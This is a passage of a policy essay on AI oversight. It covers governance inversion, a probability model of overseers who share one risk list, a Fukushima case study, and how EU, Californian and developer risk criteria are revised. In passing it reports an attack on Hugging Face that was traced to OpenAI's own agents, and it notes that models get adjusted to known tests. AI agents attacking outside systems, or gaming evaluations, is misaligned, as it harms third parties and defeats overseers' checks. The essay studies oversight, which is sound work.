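Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, makes the stronger claim that adding rules can weaken an organization's control over AI in general, including over the risks the rules cover. Frimpong argues that this "governance inversion" can happen when responsibility spreads across so many departments that nobody can decide, when new committees have no power, when control passes to outside suppliers, or when layers of approval delay urgent action. It goes further than decoupling because the added rules themselves weaken control.

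The multitask example can produce a similar result. Suppose the extra overseers raise *w* to 5, but dealing with them uses up 20 of the developer's 100 units. The developer then spends 77 of the remaining 80 on the checked risk and 3 on the other, less on each than before the extra overseers arrived. This would happen even if dealing with them used up only about 7 units. But if the overseers also enlarge the budget by more than they use up, the effect could disappear.

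Frimpong offers no data of his own. He presents six propositions for others to test, and says that inversion doesn't happen in every organization. He writes mainly about organizations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, rather than the developers that train the models.

His evidence comes partly from a survey of 351 organizations by Frimpong and Botchey (2026), *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* Of the 285 that described the authority of their most senior AI governance role, 58 said it could approve or veto systems, 113 called it advisory and 39 called it symbolic. This is reasonable evidence that many such roles are weak, although the sample wasn't representative. It can't show that regulation weakened them, because the survey was done at one point in time and didn't measure how much regulation each organization faced. Many organizations had no formal role at all, which suggests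 too little governance rather than too much.

A better test would measure how long organizations take to shut down a faulty system, before and after a new rule, and compare them with similar organizations that the rule doesn't cover.

### Why developers work on unlisted risks

Developers also do safety work that no overseer requires. Only 11 of the 35 IBM developers mentioned regulation when ranking risks, yet Lee and colleagues found them adding human approval, limits on tools, records of what an agent did, and ways to undo its actions. One reason was that business clients in regulated or high-stakes fields wanted a record of each step, and a developer who couldn't supply one might lose the sale.

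Liability is another reason. According to Thubron, OpenAI responded to the Raine lawsuit with changes that included stopping ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, though it relaxed some other mental health restrictions a month later. Tulfo and Liu report that Character.AI removed open-ended chat for minors in 2025. California also passed its first chatbot law that year, so the lawsuits may not have been the only cause.

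Staff may also care about a danger for its own sake. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some higher-level thinking even without a bonus, and OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance before any release test required it. But the company overruled its expert testers when the user data looked good, so staff concern may not be enough when a launch is at stake.

These motives are weakest for harm to people who are neither customers nor likely to sue. The IBM developers paid less attention to job losses and users' privacy than to product failures, and 15 of the 35 developers described risks they thought were at least partly someone else's responsibility. If overseers can add only a few checks, they should probably start with harms to outsiders, because customers seldom complain about them and courts struggle to trace them to one company.

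## When every overseer misses the same risk: the arithmetic and the Fukushima case

Adding an overseer should make it less likely that a danger goes unnoticed. How much less likely depends on whether the overseers all work from the same list of risks.

Suppose four overseers examine an AI model that has one serious danger. Any list of risks has a 0.1 chance of omitting that danger. An overseer whose list includes it has a 0.7 chance of catching it, and one whose list omits it doesn't look for it. These numbers are invented to show how the arithmetic works, because nobody has measured the real probabilities.

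If all four overseers use one shared list, the chance that they all miss the danger is:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3⁴ = 0.107

The 0.1 is the chance that the list omits the danger, in which case nobody can catch it. The rest is the chance that the list includes the danger but all four overseers miss it.

If the overseers write their lists independently, each misses the danger with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.37. The chance that they all miss it is:

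(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3)⁴ = 0.019

Sharing a list therefore makes it nearly six times as likely that all the overseers miss the danger. But each overseer catches it 63% of the time whether or not they share a list, so a government that assessed them one at a time would see no difference.

Adding a fifth overseer lowers the chance of a joint miss from 0.019 to 0.007 with independent lists, but only from 0.107 to 0.102 with a shared one. Better staff don't help much with a shared list either. If every overseer caught listed dangers with probability 0.9 instead of 0.7, the chance of a joint miss would still be 0.100.

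Real lists are never fully independent, because the people who write them read the same papers and remember the same incidents. Suppose half of each list's omissions come from a cause that affects every list. The chance of a joint miss is then 0.062, and adding overseers cannot bring it below 0.05, so the overlap between overseers' omissions matters more than the number of overseers. The model also assumes that overseers make their testing mistakes independently, which is too optimistic if they share test software.

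### The case for a common list

Overseers lose skill when they work alone. Separate lists do worse than the shared one if writing their own criteria lowers each overseer's chance of catching a listed danger from 0.7 to below about 0.475, a fall of about a third. A fall that large is easy to imagine at a new institute with a dozen staff who have to design their own biology tests.

A shared list can also be more complete, because it draws on everyone's knowledge. If this cuts the list's omission rate from 10% to about 1.1%, the shared list does as well as four independent ones.

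That is a large improvement, but overseers could achieve it by writing their lists separately and then combining them. The combined list would omit the danger only if all four overseers had omitted it, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that all four would miss the danger would fall to 0.008, lower than if they had kept their lists separate. This assumes that they would still have as much time for each risk on a longer list.

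Committees rarely keep everything, though. If this one kept only the risks that appeared on at least three of the four lists, the common list would omit the danger about 5% of the time, and the chance of a joint miss would be 0.060. The committee would discard the risks that only one or two lists included, and catching those is the main benefit of having four lists.

Overseers can also share a list and look beyond it. Suppose each one also searches on its own and has a 0.2 chance of finding a danger that the shared list omits. If these searches are independent and don't reduce the overseers' skill at the rest of their work, the chance of a joint miss falls from 0.107 to 0.048. The duty in the EU's Code of Practice to search for unlisted risks could have this effect, if developers take it seriously.

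| Arrangement | Chance that all four miss | Chance that all five miss |
|---|---|---|
| One shared list | 0.107 | 0.102 |
| Separate lists, with half of the omissions common to all | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| Shared list plus each overseer's own search | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| Fully independent lists | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| Independent lists combined into one | 0.008 | 0.002 |

The arithmetic leaves out some other arguments for and against common criteria. Such criteria stop a developer from choosing whichever overseer asks the fewest questions, and a correction to a common list can reach everyone at once. But developers may neglect whatever the list omits, and an overseer who disagrees with an accepted method has to explain why.

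### The wave that the common method left out

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant is a real case in which several organizations relied on one method. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded the site. Three reactors lost cooling and their fuel melted. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, according to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety standards for nuclear power.

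The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the plant. The main buildings stood 10 metres above sea level, and the seawater pumps that carried away heat stood at only 4 metres. The table shows how estimates of the largest likely tsunami changed.

| Estimate or event | Height above sea level |
|---|---|
| Original design | 3.1 m |
| TEPCO's estimate using the civil engineers' method, 2002 | 5.7 m |
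| TEPCO's update with newer seabed and tide data, 2009 | 6.1 m |
| TEPCO's trial calculation with a different earthquake model, about 2008 | About 15 m |
| Actual tsunami just before landfall, 2011 | About 13.1 m |
| Actual flooding across much of the site, 2011 | 14–15 m |

The original 3.1 metres was the height that a 1960 tsunami from Chile reached at a nearby port. There was no record of a large earthquake directly offshore, so the designers didn't assume one. Relying on historical records was normal practice worldwide in the 1960s, but engineers elsewhere commonly added a margin, for example by assuming that the region's worst recorded earthquake would happen at the point closest to the plant. The IAEA found that the earthquake assessment for Fukushima Daiichi's first two reactors did not include this margin.

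In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunami heights, and TEPCO and other Japanese nuclear operators adopted it. The method included a standard set of places where tsunamis could start, based on historical data. That set had no tsunami-generating earthquake in the part of the Japan Trench, a deep offshore fault, that faces Fukushima Daiichi. Every estimate made with the method therefore left out large waves from that area, even when engineers did the calculation correctly.

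Acton and Hibbs (2012) point out in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* that the common method also dealt only with the height of the water, leaving out the force of the wave and the debris it carries. IAEA guidance published in 2003 covered both. TEPCO also apparently left the plant's detailed layout out of its calculations, although the method required it. In the four-overseer model, the missing earthquake is an omission from the shared list, and the missing layout is one user's failure to apply the list well.

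The Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion had already filled the main gap in 2002, when it proposed a model that allowed for an earthquake in the trench off Fukushima. TEPCO tried this model between 2007 and 2009, assuming a magnitude of 8.3, and found that water could reach about 15 metres and flood the main buildings. Acton and Hibbs, writing three years before the IAEA report, instead linked the company's 2008 result of over 15 metres to a repeat of an earthquake in 869. Either way, TEPCO had a figure about two and a half times its official estimate.

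TEPCO doubted the result and wanted more research. It and other operators asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review the earthquake assumptions, and that review was still going on in March 2011. Meanwhile, TEPCO took no extra precautions, and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), required none. Acton and Hibbs report that TEPCO told NISA about the calculation only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The IAEA lists NISA among the bodies that thought the analysis needed further study, which may mean that NISA knew something about it earlier.

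The plant's equipment failed in the way the model predicts for overseers. Nuclear engineers use several layers of protection so that if one fails, another works. The tsunami overcame the first three layers together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Eleven of the twelve emergency diesel generators in service stopped working, mostly because the sea had destroyed the pumps that cooled them. Having twelve generators protected the plant well against a fault in one of them, but very little against a flood.

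### What the 2007 review examined

In June 2007, less than four years before the accident, ten experts from nine countries and IAEA staff spent six days in Japan reviewing its nuclear regulation at the government's request. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes how the team compared NISA with the IAEA's standards in eight areas, including legal powers, organization, licensing, inspections and management. They read documents, interviewed officials and watched an inspection at a power plant.

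The team was reviewing the regulator, so its task did not include recalculating the tsunami height at any plant. The IAEA calls such a review "neither an inspection nor an audit", and one of the review's stated aims is to harmonize how countries regulate. It exerts normative pressure because senior regulators visit each other and pass on what they consider good practice.

The reviewers did notice weaknesses that mattered in 2011. They found that Japan had no legal rules on accidents worse than those a plant was designed for, because officials considered the plants safe enough. They also found that events at foreign plants, such as breaks in feed-water pipes and a clogged sump, had usually not led to countermeasures in Japan, and they recommended that NISA make sure operators learned from them.

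But the advice about severe accidents was mild. The team suggested that NISA "should continue to develop" its approach, which an official could easily read as approval. The IAEA later concluded that this advice had not led to further efforts.

The reviewers also found that NISA was effectively independent of the government agency that promoted nuclear power, although they thought the law could make this clearer. Acton and Hibbs consider NISA's lack of independence from industry perhaps the greater problem. A review that focused on relations between government agencies could easily have underestimated it.

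The reviewers came close to the hazard in two ways. Their leader, André-Claude Lacoste, headed the French nuclear regulator, and France had spent much of the previous decade improving its plants' flood defences. The team also visited TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. On 16 July, about two weeks after the review ended, an earthquake stronger than the plant was designed for broke an underground fire-fighting pipe there, and water flooded one of the reactor buildings.

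### People who prepared for a larger flood

Evidence from several other plants suggests that people could reasonably have foreseen the tsunami, so it seems fair to call it a shared blind spot.

The Onagawa nuclear plant stands about 75 miles north of Fukushima and belongs to another company, Tohoku Electric. Acton and Hibbs report that before construction, a civil engineer at the company who knew the local history of tsunamis insisted on moving the site to higher ground, farther from the sea. The 2011 tsunami devastated the town of Onagawa. The plant lost four of its five outside power lines but escaped serious damage.

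Tohoku Electric moved the site in 1979, more than twenty years before the common method existed. Onagawa is therefore good evidence that Japanese engineers could reach a different judgment, but not that a rival method was generally more reliable. We remember this engineer because a huge wave came. Others may have insisted on expensive precautions that their plants never needed.

A more recent example is the Tokai-2 plant, about 100 miles south of Fukushima, whose owner was improving its tsunami defences when the wave arrived. The owner had built a wall around two pits containing seawater pumps but had finished sealing the pipe openings in only one. The unsealed pit flooded and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators, but the pumps for the other two generators were in the sealed pit and stayed dry. The company had the same national regulator as TEPCO, so the regulator's inaction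 didn't prevent an operator from doing more.

The Chinshan plant in Taiwan had reactors of essentially the same design as two of those at Fukushima. Its builders planned for a tsunami of 10.73 metres, put the plant 12 metres above sea level and placed emergency water reservoirs at 62 metres. A wave like the one at Fukushima would probably still have flooded the site, but the backup generators, at 22 metres, and the reservoirs would have been well above the water.

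France's experience came from its own flood in December 1999, when a storm surge at high tide exceeded what the designers of the Blayais plant had planned for. It flooded two reactors and cut some of their power. Regulators then ordered all nineteen French nuclear power stations to identify every phenomenon that could flood them, including combinations of events. Plants raised their sea walls and waterproofed rooms containing emergency equipment. The work took seven years and cost about €110 million.

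France learned from the flood at Blayais, which its regulators' earlier criteria had missed. The case also supports common regulation, because one incident led to changes at all nineteen stations. Belgium included Blayais in a safety review of its own plants. Japan belonged to the international agency that studied the flood, and Japanese experts knew about it, but according to industry officials they did not rigorously re-examine flood protection at home.

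### A common method, a captured regulator or ignored warnings

The common method explains TEPCO's estimates of 5.7 and 6.1 metres fairly well, but not why the company did so little after calculating 15 metres. From then on, TEPCO knew a much larger wave was possible, so the hazard was no longer a blind spot for the company.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up the Fukushima investigation commission, NAIIC, as the first independent commission in the Diet's history. Rappler quotes the commission's conclusion that the accident was "the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO" and was clearly "man-made". Such collusion is a strong form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

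There is good evidence that NISA was weak on tsunamis. A senior official told Acton and Hibbs that it had "neither commissioned nor reviewed" calculations of how far a tsunami would run up the slope at Fukushima Daiichi. When TEPCO raised its estimate to 5.7 metres, NISA did not update the licensing documents. Its technical support agency employed experts on loan from industry, who may have been reluctant to criticise their employers. The operators had a common method, but the support agency apparently didn't use it to check their work. A better method would have achieved little if nobody at NISA was going to do the calculations.

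Capture can't be the whole explanation, because Japanese regulators took earthquakes seriously. They tightened the seismic guidelines in 2006. Although the shaking in 2011 was stronger than the plant was designed for, the IAEA found no sign that it had damaged the main safety features. A regulator that simply served the industry would probably have been lenient about earthquakes too. Much of NISA's funding went to earthquake safety, and no tsunami experts helped write the tsunami clauses in the 2006 guidelines.

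The focus on earthquakes may even have made the plant more vulnerable to flooding. The designers put the emergency generators and batteries on the floor inside the plant buildings to protect them from shaking, and the rooms were not waterproof. In 1991 a leaking pipe let water into the emergency power room of the first reactor, so TEPCO had already seen that water could reach this equipment. The company's later probability studies still left out flooding.

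After 2008 the main failure was TEPCO's response to a warning. The company asked for a review of its own calculation, but it sent the question to the society whose method the new result contradicted, and it left the plant unchanged while it waited. Following the accepted method gave managers a respectable reason to delay, much like the unread economic forecasts in Meyer and Rowan's example. This is an interpretation that the investigators did not establish, but it would explain why a common method can continue to do harm after somebody has found its error.

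The model needs a change to cover this, because it assumes that one warning is enough. Suppose instead that nobody acts until two or three of the four overseers have caught the danger. With the original numbers, the chance that nobody acts is:

| Overseers who must catch the danger | One shared list | Independent lists |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.107 | 0.019 |
| At least two | 0.175 | 0.146 |
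| At least three | 0.413 | 0.472 |

Independent lists lose most of their advantage if two overseers have to agree, and they do worse if three must. Often only one overseer gives a warning, and the others can't confirm it because they weren't looking for that danger. Different criteria are useful mainly to a government or company willing to act on a lone warning, at least by taking cheap precautions while it investigates. TEPCO could have sealed the generator rooms before settling whether the wave would be 6 metres or 15.

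### Did Japan share too much or too little?

Acton and Hibbs argue that the accident was preventable because better international practice already existed. The IAEA had called for computer modelling of tsunamis as early as 1983, while NISA's main guideline on reactor design, last updated in 1990, did not specifically mention tsunamis. IAEA standards also required regular reassessment of hazards at each site, which Japanese rules did not. Acton and Hibbs's lesson is almost the opposite of a warning against common criteria, since Japan might have found the danger in time if it had been more like other countries.

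This argument is persuasive about flooding. Japanese operators shared a method but learned too little from abroad, so they had the disadvantages of a common list without the benefit of wider knowledge.

But international practice had gaps too. According to the IAEA, TEPCO's probability studies covered accidents in only one reactor at a time, as did studies in other member countries. As was typical, its accident plans did not allow for several reactors failing together or for a disaster that blocked outside help, both of which happened at Fukushima. Many European plants also had no complete alternative way to remove heat if they lost their usual water supply. Germany didn't require one, and in France only a reactor still under construction had one, although some Swiss and Dutch plants used wells. If Japan had fully followed international practice, its operators would probably have expected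 a higher wave, but they might still have had no plan for three damaged reactors.

### What carries over to other fields

Overseers in any field can be too confident in something because several of them have approved it. NISA, its technical agency and a separate Nuclear Safety Commission formally oversaw Fukushima Daiichi, and the IAEA had reviewed the regulator. Acton and Hibbs describe no independent calculation of the tsunami by any of these bodies. An AI developer that lists five evaluators may be in a similar position if all five take the same assumption from the developer. Outsiders should ask which of the five checked that assumption.

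The ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) relays a distinction between two kinds of regulation. In "homework style" regulation, the authority sets tasks and treats a plant as safe if the operator completes them. In "objective-driven" regulation, the authority sets a goal, such as protecting residents in an accident, and the operator decides how to reach it. A common list of AI tests can easily lead to "homework style" regulation. Objectives leave more room to notice an omission, but they also give a developer more room to choose convenient evidence, and an overseer needs skilled staff to challenge that evidence.

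Some precautions work even when the list of risks is incomplete. A watertight generator room protects against a tsunami, a storm surge or a burst pipe, so its designer doesn't have to predict which will happen. Restricting what an AI agent can access works the same way, as in the housing-office example.

Other parts of the Fukushima case apply less well to AI. Tsunamis leave physical evidence, and researchers had found layers of sediment suggesting that huge waves struck the region about once every thousand years. The most capable AI systems have existed for only a few years, so there is much less history to check a list of risks against. Tsunami estimates are also easy to compare because they are all in metres, whereas two AI evaluators who disagree about whether a model is deceptive may have tested different things.

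Unlike the risk of a tsunami, AI risks can also change in response to safety standards. Developers adjust their models to known tests, and attackers look for whatever the safeguards don't cover, so a shared omission in AI oversight may become more dangerous once people know about it. But AI overseers can try a different test within days, while a nuclear operator may need years to raise a sea wall.

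One accident also can't show how often common methods fail. People study Fukushima because the method's omission was disastrous, and they have less reason to study places where the same method gave an adequate answer. The case shows that competent engineers can share an omission for years, but AI overseers can't use it to estimate whether their own lists omit one danger in ten or one in a hundred.

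## How shared risk lists and thresholds are revised

Japan's nuclear operators kept using their shared tsunami assessment method for nine years, even though a government body had proposed a way to fill its main gap in the year the method appeared. In AI oversight, how long a similar gap lasts depends on who is allowed to change the criteria, what they have to prove and how long the procedure takes.

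| Criteria | Who can start a change | Evidence needed | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Commission | Technical change that has left the threshold out of date | No fixed review; three to six months for objections |
| EU list of high-risk uses | Commission | A risk at least as great as those already listed, in one of eight areas | Yearly review; three to six months for objections |
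| EU list of banned practices | Commission, or lawmakers amending a bill | For the Commission, a serious harm that no EU law covers well enough | Yearly review, then ordinary legislation |
| Models the EU treats as posing systemic risk | Commission, alone or after an alert from its scientific panel | Evidence about a particular model | Any time |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, with the participants | No set test | No date in the AI Act |
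| California's definition of a frontier model | Department of Technology recommends, legislature decides | Technical developments, research and accepted standards | Yearly, first due by 1 January 2027 |
| European standards | Standards bodies | Judgment of experts and national members | Review at least every five years |
| A developer's own framework | The developer | Whatever the developer finds persuasive | Any time |

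The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, a measure that updates the details of a law without the full legislative process. The Omnibus kept the rule that Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. The Commission can therefore complete a revision fairly easily, but no deadline requires it to start one.

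The Commission can add high-risk uses in the same way, but only within the eight areas already in the Act, and each new use must be at least as risky as those already listed. Chatbots that offer emotional support may be hard to add under these rules. When one member state asked whether they should count as high-risk, the Commission replied that most of them fit none of the listed uses. It isn't obvious that they belong in any of the eight areas either. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the first review of the areas themselves is due by August 2028, with further reviews every four years.

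Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office at any time if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is capable enough to count as posing systemic risk. An alert can bring one overlooked model under scrutiny, but it doesn't add a new type of risk to anyone's list.

California's yearly recommendations have a similar limit. They concern which models and developers count as "frontier" and which developers count as large, so the department doesn't have to reconsider the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also requires the department to follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

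### The ban on AI-made intimate images

The European Commission had evidence for a new ban well before lawmakers adopted one. For its first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials sorted 3,791 incidents that the OECD had collected between January 2024 and May 2025 and examined about 30% of them in detail. Among the harmful practices that the existing bans didn't clearly cover, they singled out tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Some of the 547 people and organizations that answered a consultation in summer 2025 had raised the same problem.

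At a meeting in May 2025, most member states saw no need to change the list of bans, because the bans had applied for only three months and nobody was enforcing them yet. The Commission's review of the list was due that August, but it missed the deadline, as MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) noted. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, it included no ban on AI nudity apps.

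In late December Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Users were soon making realistic sexual images of women and girls. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group AI Forensics of at least 6,700 such images between 5 and 6 January. On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban.

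They didn't succeed at once. The lead members left a ban on nudification apps out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*, and some lawmakers doubted that the EU needed one, since the Commission already considered the Grok images illegal. But making an image illegal doesn't necessarily ban the tool that makes it. *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that the Commission confirmed in March that the AI Act did not ban even apps that generate child abuse imagery. Member states added the ban to their draft position on 10 March, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole package (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*).

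The remaining dates come from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*, and the published law.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 March | The Council, which represents member states, agrees its position, including the ban |
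| 26 March | Parliament adopts its position by 569 votes to 45 |
| April | Negotiations between the two fail |
| 7 May | They reach a deal after nine hours of talks |
| 16 June | Parliament approves the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions |
| 29 June | The Council approves it |
| 8 July | The presidents of both institutions sign the law |
| 27 July | The law enters into force |
| 2 December | The ban applies |

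It took about eleven months to get from the Grok feature to a binding rule. The scandal probably explains the timing, because neither the Commission nor most member states had acted on the earlier evidence. There was also some luck, because the Omnibus, a bill amending the AI Act, was already under negotiation. Only legislation can change the list of bans, so without the Omnibus the change would have required a new bill.

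The yearly review played little part. The Commission published it on 20 May, 13 days after the deal, and even then described the lack of a ban only as a potential gap for further analysis. Because officials finished the report after the scandal, hindsight may have influenced which older incidents they emphasised.

The ban corrects a weakness described earlier, the reliance on what a provider says its product is for. It covers both tools intended to make the forbidden material and any system on the market that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without reasonable safeguards. A provider therefore can't avoid the ban by advertising its product as a general image editor. For child abuse material, the European Union also allows testers to check whether a system complies, where national law gives them a defence. Without that exception, the testing might itself break the ban.

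### Developers can revise faster, in either direction

A developer can change its own framework without parliamentary approval or public consultation. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic defended the change with an argument about less careful competitors, which may be right but was judged by the same people the pledge had bound.

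California's SB 53 has made such changes more visible. A large developer that materially changes its published framework must release the new version with a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission. It can therefore lower a standard before explaining why, and the state will then check whether it follows the weaker version.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows why speed is also valuable. Within weeks of tracing the attack to its own agents on 20 July 2026, the company had tightened its controls on Astra and was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. If the Commission had adopted a delegated act that same day, Parliament and the Council could still have objected to it in October. But a company can loosen its rules as quickly as it tightens them, and a rewrite begun after an accident isn't necessarily stricter in every part.

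### Two years is a long time

Estimates from 2026, including those of Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, suggest that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. Suppose an overseer reviews its criteria every two years. That leaves room for six doublings:

2^(24/4) = 2^6 = 64

A model that could handle one-hour tasks at the first review would have successors handling 64-hour tasks at the next. If the doubling time were seven months, close to METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, they would handle tasks of about 11 hours. At the faster rate, task length would still grow by a factor of 8 between yearly reviews. The same factor applies to the Commission's first report, because its incident data was almost a year old at publication.

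Longer tasks don't bring proportionally more dangers, however. "Cyberattack" can remain a sensible entry on a list while models become much better at it. The tests and thresholds under that heading will go out of date faster, because they depend on what a model can do. Grok's images, by contrast, didn't require a long task. The company only had to give millions of users access to an existing kind of ability. An overseer that scheduled reviews only by capability measurements could miss a change like that.

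### How an unlisted danger gets onto a list

Incident reports have the best record of prompting revisions so far. The Commission drew its early evidence on sexual deepfakes from them. After the attacks of summer 2026, American agencies took about three months to produce a new, voluntary definition of an incident caused by an AI agent.

The kind of reporting affects which harms are recorded. The OECD's monitor collects whatever the press describes as an AI incident, so it can pick up harms that no regulator has named, but press reports favor dramatic events with identifiable victims. California's mandatory reports are more detailed, but developers must file them only for events that meet the law's definitions, most of which involve catastrophic risk, physical injury or loss of control. A new kind of harm may fall outside all of these definitions. The Commission also excluded hypothetical risks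 from its detailed analysis, which was reasonable for a review of actual harm but means a disaster that hasn't yet happened can't enter the EU's list by this route.

The EU Code's open-ended duty to search for other risks should catch such dangers earlier, but it has not visibly led to a new category yet. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote partly to satisfy the Code, contains only the Code's four categories.

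Whistleblowers could reveal what developers leave out, but the law protects them unevenly. SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. An employee who reports a gradual psychological harm might have to rely on other laws. No category on the common list is known to have come from a whistleblower.

None of the procedures in the table formally includes forecasting. But experts' informal foresight helped create the common list, since developers wrote thresholds for models acting on their own before any model had caused a disaster that way. Foresight seems to have had more influence when specialists were drafting the first frameworks than it has now that adding a category means persuading a regulator to amend a law.

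Overseers sometimes revise by copying, as New York did when it adopted California's definition of catastrophe. The EU's intimate-image ban is a weaker example, better explained by several governments reacting to the same event, the Grok scandal. IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* describes action in the United States and Britain, and concern or investigations in Brazil, Canada and Hong Kong. European lawmakers did have a precedent, since the United States had legislated before the scandal. But the EU took its definition of child abuse material from its own 2011 directive and put the ban into its system of product rules.

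### The case for leaving rules alone

Developers plan large training runs months ahead and need to know which duties will apply. Auditors and test designers need time to learn a rule before they can enforce it, and results from different years are hard to compare if the criteria keep changing. The member states that opposed new bans in May 2025 rightly pointed out that nobody yet knew how well the existing ones worked.

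Reopening a law also lets everyone ask for other changes. The Omnibus that banned the image tools also postponed the duties for high-risk systems by at least a year. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered it through Parliament, said "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" (European Parliament). An overseer that wants to add one danger to the law may have to accept weaker rules on several others to get enough votes.

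These are good reasons to avoid constant rewriting, but they apply less to additions than to removals. The AI Act already treats adding and removing high-risk uses differently. To remove a use from the list, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a high risk and that removing it wouldn't reduce the overall level of protection. Developers face no such test when they weaken a threshold or drop a pledge. California could require them to publish their justification 30 days before such a change, instead of up to 30 days after it, and still let them tighten their rules immediately.
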